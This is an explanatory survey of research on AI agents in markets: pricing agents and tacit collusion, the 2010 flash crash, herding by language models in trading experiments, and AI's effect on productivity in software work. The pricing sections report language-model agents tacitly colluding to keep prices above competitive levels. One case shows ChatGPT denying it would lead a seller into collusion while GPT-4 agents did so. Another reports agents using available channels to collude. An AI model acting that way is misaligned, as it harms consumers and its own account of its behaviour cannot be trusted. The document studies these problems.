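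The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. One told the agent not to take actions that undermine profitability, and the other told it that pricing below the competitor will typically sell more. With the second version, prices averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price and the price that would maximize the sellers' joint profit. With the first, prices were higher and the sellers' total profit came close to the maximum. The reminder about undercutting gave the agents no new information, since agents with the first version answered yes 20 times out of 20 when the researchers asked whether a lower price would typically sell more.

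Instructions can also fail to have the effect theory predicts. Fish and colleagues told some agents to prefer profit sooner rather than later, which should weaken collusion. The average price hardly changed, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans.

A newer model reduced the problem but did not remove it. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the first version of the instructions. Prices averaged 1.79, and the reported profits imply a profit gain of about 43%.

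### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations began to use pricing software in 2017. According to Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose in local markets with two competitors after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. This pattern fits tacit collusion better than the explanation that the software simply helped each station judge its customers, since a single adopter should then have gained too.

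This evidence is still indirect. Stations chose whether to adopt the software, so something else about the markets where both stations adopted it could have raised margins. Firms also seldom disclose how their pricing software works, which makes it hard to establish why prices rose. Software can also raise prices without colluding. Lee cites work by Brown and MacKay, who found that prices rise for all sellers when some can change prices faster than others.

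### Threat or too little exploration?

Calvano and colleagues attribute the high prices in their experiment to a learned threat, since undercutting led to punishment. Other economists suspect that programs often keep prices high because they stop experimenting too early. Suppose a seller in the two-price example tries the low price only in rounds when its rival's price also happens to be low. It earns 5 each time, compared with 10 when both prices are high. Its estimates then favour the high price, it stops trying the low one, and it never discovers that it could earn 15. Hadfield and Koh cite Abada and Lambin, who found that forcing programs to explore more pushes prices towards the competitive level. (Dou and colleagues describe a similar trap for trading programs.)

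How long high prices last depends on which explanation is right. If the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, no seller gains by undercutting, so even well-managed firms have no reason to change their software. If the cause is too little exploration, a firm with better software could profit by undercutting the others, and competition might correct the mistake.

The two causes also call for different investigations. To find a threat of punishment, an investigator can force a price cut and watch the response. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could demand copies of pricing programs and test them in a replica of the industry, which they could never do with human managers. If the cause is too little exploration, forcing a price cut may reveal no punishment, and the investigator would instead have to look for profitable price cuts that the programs never make.

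Language models fit neither explanation neatly. Fish and colleagues found that only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, they returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 0.04 on average, and it fell by about as much when the sentence recommended undercutting. Yet the agents retaliated only mildly, even with the instructions that led to higher prices. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower in one round, an agent's price was only about 0.01 lower in the next. The agents may therefore have been avoiding price wars that their rivals would hardly have started. Fish and colleagues do not know what in the models' training produces this caution.

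According to *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), the way a firm deploys an agent also helps determine whether prices end up near the competitive level or above it, so auditors need to examine the deployment as well as the prompt and the underlying model.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that authorities should measure prices, since high prices harm consumers whatever process produced them. Prices are a reasonable measure of harm, but the cause still matters for choosing a remedy. For example, making the programs explore more won't help much if they have learned to punish undercutting.

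### Would it happen in a real market?

One objection to the 2020 experiment is that the programs learned far too slowly. With typical settings they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years at five minutes a round. Firms could train their programs in simulations first, but what a program learns with one rival transfers poorly to another. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The objection is much weaker for language models, which need no such training and reached high prices within 300 rounds.

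Another objection is that the sellers all used the same program. Keppo and colleagues made the sellers differ, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They set an agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit, and gave some agents less data on competitors' past prices.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
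| One with more price data, one with less | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices. In the two-price example, one impatient seller would bring the price all the way down, but here nearly half of the increase remained. A difference in model size had almost no effect, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Adding sellers eventually lowered prices too. The peak at three sellers may be partly due to the measure, since the competitive price usually falls when another seller joins.

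Lee mixed models from four companies in a market with four sellers. He used the cheapest version of each model, with reasoning turned down as far as possible, and ran every combination 20 times. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 79% with Claude, 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. With GPT it was zero or below because prices, rather than being competed down, drifted so far above the joint maximum that the sellers lost customers. This was bad for buyers as well.

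On average, markets that mixed models were about as collusive as those where every seller used the same model, and only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini opened with the highest price. Those that included Claude were less collusive, because Claude opened lower and followed its rivals' prices down. A market with two GPT sellers never settled.

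The seller that raised the price gained little. DeepSeek took the largest share of the extra profit, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The others priced a few cents below Gemini, which responded to a new price cut only about one time in five. Similarly, when Fish and colleagues paired agents given two different sets of instructions, the agent with the lower price earned more. If sellers chose their models by profit, many might pick DeepSeek, leaving no one to raise the price. In Lee's experiment, a market with only DeepSeek captured just 24% of the possible gain.

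These results make it hard to say how many sellers are enough to protect buyers. Keppo and colleagues found little collusion with five DeepSeek agents, while Lee found a great deal with four Claude or Gemini agents. Q-learning programs still had a profit gain of 56% with four sellers. But in early experiments with people, tacit collusion was rare with three sellers and almost never occurred with four.

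Another objection is that the simulated markets are too simple. Calvano and colleagues tested the effects of several complications separately. Random swings in demand reduced the profit gain from 85% to between 70% and 80%, depending on the size of the swings. When one seller entered and left the market at random, the gain fell below 60%. They did not test lasting shocks to one firm's costs, which could make collusion harder because a rival would have to work out whether a price cut was an attempt to undercut it or the result of lower costs.

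Sellers in other kinds of market may also collude without profiting from it. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested language models in auctions where both buyers and sellers name prices. Sellers colluded more when they could message one another, but they often earned less in total than sellers who coordinated less. Most pricing experiments don't allow messages, but real agents may have email. Fish and colleagues cite a test by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, in which language models used the channels available to them to collude.

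### Buying agents can push prices down

Agents that buy can help keep prices down, even if they choose imperfectly. In an invented example, 100 people might buy a gadget that costs nothing to make. Half of them value it at $100 and the other half at $40. The only seller can charge $100 and earn $5,000 from 50 sales, or charge $40 and earn $4,000 from 100 sales. She charges $100, so the buyers gain nothing.

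Now each person has a buying agent, and 15 of the agents wrongly treat a $100 buyer as a $40 buyer. At $100 the seller makes only 35 sales and earns $3,500, so she earns more by charging $40. Everyone then buys, and the 50 people who value the gadget most gain $60 each. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which buying agents' mistakes lower prices in this way, and consumers can end up better off even after subtracting the losses from those mistakes.

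If 15 agents had made the opposite mistake, treating $40 buyers as $100 buyers, the price would have stayed at $100 and each of those buyers would have lost $60.

An agent could also push prices down on purpose. In a model by Ichihashi and Smolin, an AI adviser biases its recommendations so that a monopolist lowers its price. In the gadget market, an adviser to all 100 people could recommend against buying at any price above $40, even to those who would pay $90. If buyers follow this advice, the seller's best price is $40, and at that price the advice is right for everyone. No buyer has to give anything up once the seller has cut her price, unlike the drivers in Braess's network whom the navigation app had to keep on slower roads. The adviser needs enough followers, because the seller would ignore a single customer who refused to pay more.

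Buying agents might also restrain sellers who collude, since those sellers face much the same choice as a single seller. The pricing experiments didn't test this, because they used fixed demand formulas in place of buying agents. Careful comparison shopping may not be enough, though. When Calvano and colleagues made the products identical, so that every buyer took the cheapest, the profit gain was still above 77%. When buyers switch easily, a seller who undercuts attracts more customers, but the punishment for undercutting can also be harsher.

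### When nobody agreed on the price

Laws against collusion generally require an agreement, as Lee notes. Managers who agree on a price and use software to keep to it have formed an ordinary cartel. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues make the same point in an article on competition policy, which describes several ways algorithms can help firms collude without raising new legal questions.

The case is less clear when competitors buy their software from the same supplier. Hadfield and Koh warn of "backdoor collusion", in which the supplier sells agents that are good at keeping prices high together. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that tells clients to be wary of adopting software on the understanding that it will help stabilise prices across the industry.

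The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, targeted information sharing. Keppo and colleagues think their experiment supports this approach, because prices fell when one seller had less data than the other. But a ban on sharing could leave all sellers with equally little data, which may have a different effect.

When each firm buys its own software and tells it only to make a profit, there may be no agreement between firms for authorities to find. In *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) say that authorities have been lenient towards tacit collusion partly because they thought people could rarely achieve it, and partly because a remedy is hard to design. A court can forbid competitors to discuss prices, but it can't sensibly forbid them to look at each other's prices. If software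 colludes more easily than people do, this leniency will let more harmful cases through. Calvano and colleagues therefore call for a change of policy, and for computer scientists, economists and legal scholars to work out the details together.

A firm may not know that its agent is keeping prices high. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, its answer was no, yet agents running on a GPT-4 model did so in their experiment. It is also unclear whether banning collusion in the instructions would help. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to instructions to avoid collusion, but Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the prompt did not reduce it. The Justice Department has signalled that ignorance will not be much of a defence. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, department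 official Daniel Glad said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Prosecutors would still generally have to prove an agreement, however, because a speech does not change the law.

Even if the law dropped this requirement, courts would still have to decide which firm to hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, a rule against leading prices upwards would have applied to the seller using Gemini. The sellers using Claude and DeepSeek made more profit than that seller by charging slightly less than a rival, which competition law normally encourages.

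## Can trading agents destabilise financial markets?

When the price of headphones falls, more people buy them, which stops the fall. In a financial market, a falling price can also bring in more sellers. Many funds sell once their losses reach a limit, investors who bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell to repay the lender, and some traders sell because they take any fall as a sign that others know bad news. These sales lower the price further, which can set off another round of selling. Trading programs can complete many rounds before a person notices the first.

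### How a small fall becomes a large one

Suppose that each 1% fall in a share's price causes sales that lower the price by a further k%. A shock of s% then ends as a fall of

s(1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = s/(1 − k),

provided that k is below 1. If k is 0.8, a 1% shock leads to further falls of 0.8%, 0.64% and so on, for a total of 5%. If k is 0.5, the total is only 2%. If k is 1 or more, each fall is at least as large as the one before, and the sum has no limit. Real falls stop at some point because sellers run out, buyers find the price attractive or the exchange halts trading, but the formula leaves all of this out.

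The ratio k depends on how much people sell when the price falls and on how far their sales move the price. In a hypothetical market, a 1% fall triggers sales of $80 million, and every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, so k is 0.8.

Faster selling raises k because bargain hunters need time to act. Suppose these investors buy $30 million worth of a share for every 1% fall because they think it has become cheap, but take a day to decide. If each round of sales also takes a day, net sales are $50 million for every 1% fall, k is 0.5, and a 1% shock ends as a 2% fall. If programs complete a round every second, the same 1% shock becomes a fall of about 4.5% in nine seconds, before any bargain hunter has acted.

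The effect of a shock also depends on how similar the traders' rules are. Suppose the sales come from 100 funds, each selling $8 million of shares once the price has fallen by a set limit. If the limits are spread evenly between 0 and 10%, each 1% fall triggers ten funds, and a 1% shock ends as a 5% fall. If every fund sets its limit at 1%, a 0.9% shock triggers no sales, but a 1% shock triggers $800 million in sales at once and ends as a 9% fall. A market of similar programs can therefore look calmer than a varied one until the price falls to their shared limit.

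Each sale lowers the price more when there are fewer buyers. If half the buyers withdraw, $50 million of sales is enough to lower the price by 1%, and k doubles to 1.6. The price then keeps falling until all 100 funds have sold, even if their limits are evenly spread, and ends up down 17%. Buyers often withdraw because the price is falling quickly, so k can rise during a crash.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

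On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. MarketWatch published an edited summary, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which gives the timing of events almost to the second.

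The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Markets were already nervous about Greek debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

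High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell at great speed and rarely hold much for long, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell by 3%. With few other buyers left, they began to pass contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before.

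This "hot-potato" trading raised the volume without adding real demand. The fund's program responded to volume, so it sold faster. Under a rule to sell 9% of volume, 27,000 such trades lead to about 2,400 further sales. By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price had dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It sold some 35,000 contracts before the low point and more than half of its order afterwards, mostly while the price was rising. The market could therefore absorb an order of that size, but there were too few buyers at 2:45.

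### What the fast traders did

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much each traded and how much it held. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders. Around 190 others, which they called market makers, also bought and sold all day while holding little, but traded far less often.

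Neither group could have absorbed the fund's order. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Kirilenko and colleagues connect this to a theory by Huang and Wang, in which a crash can happen without bad news. Being ready to buy at any moment costs money, so traders keep only enough capacity for ordinary days, and a large, sudden sale exceeds it.

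Kirilenko and colleagues agree with the regulators on most of the facts, partly because the regulators drew on an early version of their paper. The regulators stress a sell program that ignored prices, and how it interacted with other programs. Kirilenko and colleagues focus on whether the fast traders behaved differently in the crash. They find that the fast traders' holdings moved with the price from second to second in much the same way as on the three previous days, while the market makers' pattern changed.

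The fast traders' normal pattern may still have made the fall worse. On ordinary days they did about 34% of the buying that took up existing offers to sell, but their share was 58% just before the price rose and 15% just after. They were buying the last contracts at the old price before slower traders could react, and they sold in the same way before the price fell. In a calm market this only brings a price change forward by a fraction of a second. The 2014 version of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko and colleagues, argued that the same pattern adds to a fall when the market is already moving one way, and concluded that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The final version draws no causal conclusion from the link between holdings and prices, since each affects the other.

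If the fast traders did behave normally, an inspector checking their programs that afternoon would have found little to fix. The harm came from ordinary programs interacting with one large order and a shortage of buyers.

Parts of the story are still disputed. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never sold directly to waiting buyers and only posted offers for others to accept. Menkveld and Yueshen, whom Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. They also suggest that the usual trading between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the regulators' explanation did not convince some people in the business.

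### Why a pause can help

During the five-second pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but nobody could trade. The exchange then reopened with an auction. A pause interrupts the loop because the price cannot fall and trigger more sales while trading is stopped, and buyers have time to arrive. The regulators reported that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. A single case cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, since the price may have become low enough to attract buyers anyway.

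Pauses by individual firms had the opposite effect in the stock market. Many firms had set their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for faulty data and decide whether to resume. Some staff went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could follow only some of the shares. Each firm had good reason to stop, but these firms usually stood ready to buy, and their customers' sell orders kept coming.

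For some of those orders, the only quotes available were placeholders, which market makers post because they must always quote a price, and which they never expect anyone to accept. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. A pause by an exchange avoids this problem because it stops buyers and sellers at the same time.

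After the crash, US exchanges began to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five minutes. The right length for a pause depends on what caused the fall. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Programs can submit new orders within five seconds, but a person needs longer to read an announcement and judge what a company is now worth.

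### Do language models follow the herd?

The trading programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules. A language model can read news and weigh arguments, but it has learned from people's writing, including that of people in a panic. It may also have learned to herd, which means ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. If falling prices lead traders to sell against their own judgement, k goes up.

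Hansen and Lee (2025) tested this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper. They repeated a 2009 experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 financial professionals, replacing the professionals with four language models and averaging the models' results. An asset starts at a price of 50. In the main version, there is a 15% chance that news has changed its value to either 0 or 100. If there is news, 95% of traders get a private signal about it that is right 70% of the time, and the rest trade at random. Traders see the earlier trades and the current price, then decide whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A market maker adjusts the price after each trade without knowing whether there is any news.

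Herding can be profitable here. In one session the earlier decisions were four purchases, one sale and one decision not to trade, and the price had reached 62. A trader with a signal knows that there is news and that most earlier traders also had signals. For her, each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.26, and each sale divides them by the same number, so the odds after these decisions are about 11.5 to 1. If her own signal is low, the odds fall to about 5 to 1, but the asset is still worth about 83 on average, so she should buy at 62. The price is lower than 83 because the market maker thinks there is probably no news.

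Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored the history in this session. It worked out that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, and so would have sold on the bad one. The other models made the same kind of choice. Hansen and Lee's 2026 results also include agents with extra guidance on how to make the most profitable decision:

| Share of decisions | Professionals | Language models | Models with guidance |
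|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Followed the crowd, profitably | 4.1% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Followed the crowd at a cost | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Went against the crowd whatever the signal | 2.4% | 0% | 6.6% |

(The remaining decisions include doing nothing after one signal or both.)

In another version, in which everyone knew there was news, herding was never profitable. The professionals still herded in about 5% of their decisions, and the language models never did.

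These results suggest that more AI does not necessarily make markets less stable. If agents like these replaced some of the professionals, fewer traders would buy or sell just because others had, which would weaken one source of feedback.

However, the agents with guidance herded far more than the professionals, and their average expected payoff was about 15 units, compared with about 4 for agents without guidance. A profit-seeking bank would presumably choose the guidance, which Hansen and Lee regard as a stand-in for the fine-tuning that financial firms would probably do. Profitable herding is not always harmful, since it brings scattered information into the price sooner. Depositors are justified in leaving a bank that really is insolvent, for example. But herding also concentrates trades on one side of the market, and prices can reverse sharply when new information arrives.

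In conference comments on *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Haoyang Liu points out that nearly all the information available to AI is public. The paper's experiment gives each trader a separate signal, so agents that rely on their signals make varied decisions. In a real market, agents that read the same news with the same model could all sell at once without copying anyone, which is the problem of correlated errors again. Liu also notes that the human results date from before 2009 and that the experiment did not include markets with both people and AI.

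Another of Hansen and Lee's tests shows how such a shared mistake could arise. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, the agents followed their signals 98.5% of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, this fell to 50.8%, and in a quarter of decisions the agents bought on bad news or sold on good news. The instructions explained the colours, but the usual meanings of red and green still influenced the choices. The four models are now old, and newer ones may handle the swap better. The same weakness could cause mistakes when an announcement means the opposite of what its wording suggests.

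### Markets made up of language models

An agent that ignores other people's trades can still follow prices. In a simulated asset market described in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language-model traders tended to expect past price changes to continue. They also showed the disposition effect, common among human investors, which is the habit of selling assets that have gained value and keeping those that have lost it. A trader who expects a fall to continue will sell, which should strengthen the feedback loop and raise k, while one who won't sell at a loss should lower it. The agents' trades also followed their expectations very closely, so a shared expectation could move the price a long way.

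*Dissecting AI Trading* also reports that changing the prompt can alter these habits, and argues that stability will depend partly on safeguards in the prompts. A firm therefore has some control over its own agents, but that alone gives it no reason to act for the market's benefit if a trend-following prompt earns more.

Other simulations have had mixed results. Hansen and Lee cite work by Henning and colleagues in which language models priced an asset close to its fundamental value, the value of the payments its owner can expect. Those agents knew the expected dividends and the interest rate, so they could calculate this value, which investors in a real company can only estimate. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports a wide range of outcomes in its own markets and concludes that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form. It also warns that agents may make prices more volatile by using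 sophisticated methods to maximise their earnings.

None of this shows what happens when people and agents trade together. *Dissecting AI Trading* lists this as an open question, along with whether agents that learn from one another would lose these habits or strengthen them.

### Programs that learn to hold back

Trading programs may also harm a market by trading too little. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. If each maximises its own profit given what the other buys, each buys about 3,330 shares, the price rises to $106.67, and each earns about $11,100. If both buy only 2,500 shares, the price rises to $105 and each earns $12,500. They earn more by keeping some of their information out of the price, at the expense of whoever sells to them for less than the share is worth.

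Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that learning programs can end up holding back in this way. As Hadfield and Koh summarise it, the programs traded an asset of unknown value and could see only its price, not each other's trades, which should make collusion harder. But much like some pricing programs, they stopped experimenting too early. A program that tries a large purchase just as random buyers push up the price earns little or loses money, and may not try one again. Once all the programs have had such experiences, they all trade cautiously.

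As a result, the price reflects less of what traders know. This is a different problem from a crash, but it could contribute to one. If programs have learned to hold back, they may also buy less when a share falls below its value, which would weaken demand when it is most needed to limit the fall. Hadfield and Koh do not report a test of this.

### What officials fear and what they have seen

Most official warnings are about many firms acting alike. The International Monetary Fund's 2024 stability report lists herding among the most cited risks of using generative AI in capital markets, according to Hansen and Lee. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned the same year that widespread use of AI could lead firms to use similar models and so make markets more correlated. In 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned of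 concentration. According to *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), the Financial Stability Board and other international bodies have also reported concerns about models that nobody can interpret and dependence on a few outside suppliers.

Hansen and Lee's experiment mainly addresses the fear of herding, and suggests that herding depends heavily on how firms instruct their agents. It does not test the other fears. For example, an outage or a faulty update at one supplier could affect many banks on the same day even if their agents never herd. Danielsson and Uthemann, whom Hansen and Lee cite, expect AI to make future crises more intense because of its speed, which the experiment also does not test.

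There is much less evidence of what AI agents have actually done to markets. The flash crash shows that automated trading can speed up a fall, but it involved no language models. In June 2026 Hansen and Lee wrote that AI adoption was still at an early stage and that its effects on whole markets had yet to appear. Survey respondents who name AI as a threat to stability may also mean something other than trading agents. According to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025), 30% of the Federal Reserve's market contacts saw AI as a possible shock within 12 to 18 months. Their main concern was that enthusiasm about AI had driven up share prices and that a change of mood could cause large losses. Those losses could happen even if people made every trade.

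## How do AI gains and losses in single firms reach the whole economy?

Share prices have risen partly because investors expect AI to make the whole economy more productive, but most of the direct evidence concerns single tasks, such as drafting a letter or writing code. Someone who finishes one task in half the time does not make her firm twice as productive, and a firm that cuts its wage bill may take customers from other firms. Economists therefore need a rule for combining the effects on tasks and firms into an effect on the whole economy.

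### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten supplied such a rule in 1978. It concerns total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If the productivity of each activity i rises by gᵢ per cent, the productivity of the whole economy rises by about

g ≈ D₁g₁ + … + Dₙgₙ,

where the weight Dᵢ is the activity's sales divided by GDP. An activity with sales worth 2% of GDP that becomes 10% more productive therefore adds about 0.2%.

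The weights can sum to more than one because firms sell to one another. Suppose a mill sells $40 of flour to a bakery, and the bakery sells $100 of bread to households, which makes up all of GDP. The weights are 0.4 for the mill and 1 for the bakery. If both firms become 1% more productive, the bakery makes 1% more bread through its own improvement and about 0.4% more because it gets more flour. GDP therefore rises by about 1.4%.

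Economists can use the formula without knowing how firms are connected, because the firms' sales already reflect those connections. The formula works because, in an efficient market, workers and machines are already where they produce the most value, so moving a few of them after a small improvement adds almost nothing to the direct gain.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in 2024. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the published version of his paper, estimates the gain for the whole economy by multiplying the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI affects roughly 4.6% of tasks over ten years and the average saving is roughly 14%, the gain is 0.046 × 0.14, or between 0.6% and 0.7%. An early draft put the gain at 0.71%, then lowered it to less than 0.55% because many of the remaining tasks depend on context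 and have no objective measure of success from which AI could learn.

These are totals for the decade, not yearly rates. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), an economics blog post, immediately objected that Acemoglu's figure came to only 0.07 percentage points a year. It called a rise of 0.71 points plausible, presumably meaning each year.

The tenfold disagreement is easy to reproduce by changing the inputs. A review by Fruits and Stout, cited by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in the study of programmers described below, finds that AI typically raises productivity on a task by 15% to 50%. If labour is the only cost, a 50% rise cuts the cost of the task by a third. Over ten years, that gives a gain of 1.5% if it applies to 4.6% of tasks, and 6.7%, or about 0.65 percentage points a year, if it applies to 20%. Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of early tools, so his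 estimate is now more useful as a worked example of the method than as a forecast.

### Where the theorem breaks down

The theorem holds for small changes because the weights stay almost the same. Suppose an engineer spends half her time writing code and half checking it. If she writes 1% faster, she finishes the whole job about 0.5% faster, as the theorem predicts.

Now suppose AI makes the writing ten times faster. A job that took 100 minutes now takes 55, with 5 for writing and 50 for checking, so she works only about 1.8 times as fast as before. Even if the writing took no time at all, she would still need 50 minutes to check it and would work only twice as fast. If each further 1% improvement in writing speed had kept adding half a per cent to her overall speed, the tenfold gain would have made her 3.2 times as fast. The actual gain is smaller because writing takes up half of her time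 at the start but only 9% at the end, so each improvement matters less than the one before and checking becomes the bottleneck.

The original weights can also understate the total gain. If customers can switch from a slow service to one that AI has made cheap, the cheap service's weight grows.

A calculation based on today's tasks also leaves out new activities, because they have no sales yet and therefore no weight. This may matter in programming, where *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the data release for a study of 160,000 developers, reports signs that programmers who use AI expand more readily into kinds of software that are new to them.

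### More code, but not more software use

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because its production leaves a record at every stage. A developer saves a group of related changes as a commit, then bundles commits into a pull request for colleagues to review and merge into the project. From time to time, the team packages the project as a release for users.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub through this process. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. Non-adopters from the same year would have been a less reliable comparison, because many may have been using AI privately.

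The effects below are cumulative. They cover autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task on their own.

| Stage | Output after adopting all the tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

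Commits rise by 180%, but releases rise by only 30%. Autocomplete alone shows the same pattern, with 228% more lines of code, 36% more commits and 10% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with new human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all, and higher values mean easier replacement. For a single stage with equal weights, a simplification of their model, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

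Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the code coming in and H is the human effort, both measured relative to their old levels. If the code doubles and people do no more than before, output rises by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and no amount of code would raise it further. If the human effort doubles as well, output doubles.

Part of the decline from stage to stage may occur simply because a line of code or a commit is not a fixed amount of work. If agents write longer programs for the same purpose, or commit more often, the early stages will show a large increase even without a bottleneck later on. The figures for releases are less affected, although releases also vary in size.

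Developers can ship more software without people using more of it. Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. From mid-2025, new apps multiplied on Apple's and Chrome's stores, increased less on Google Play and barely changed on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, but the data cannot show which. The study also omits most of the software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable without being downloaded.

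An estimate of the effect on all developers must also include those who use AI little or not at all. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* estimates that AI writes 29% of US developers' Python functions and has raised output, measured by online code contributions, by 3.6%. If all the AI-written functions had been additional, they would have raised the number of functions by about 41%. Functions and contributions are different measures, but the gap suggests that AI mostly wrote code that people would otherwise have written themselves. That can still be a gain if the programmers did something useful with the time they saved.

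### A company that tried to double its output

A bottleneck can also move when a firm reorganises its work. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

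Output barely changed when the officer announced the target, and the company came close to it only in the tenth month. A developer's pull requests rose by about 12% when she started using AI and kept rising as she used it more, doubling after roughly nine months. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the increase. The additional pull requests were larger and contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

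Most of the strain fell on code review. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the company did not undo a larger share of its changes, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat.

This fits the idea of a bottleneck, but it also shows that a firm can relieve one by automating the slow stage. The attenuation that Demirer and colleagues measured could therefore weaken as firms do the same. Whether the relief lasts depends on how good the automated reviews are, and the count of undone changes would not yet reflect any unnoticed weakness in them.

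He and his colleagues consider their result an upper bound for the average company. The company they studied provided AI tools without limits on use, and its gains came mainly in code projects created since 2022, with hardly any in older ones. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Once a company makes a number its target, employees also have a reason to raise that number whether or not customers benefit.

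Large gains on a task can produce only small gains in national statistics. Even if AI really doubled engineers' productivity, so that each piece of their work took half the effort, a company where engineers account for 20% of costs would cut its total costs by only 10%. If such companies' sales were worth 2% of GDP, Hulten's theorem would imply a gain of about 0.2% for the economy.

### The layoff trap

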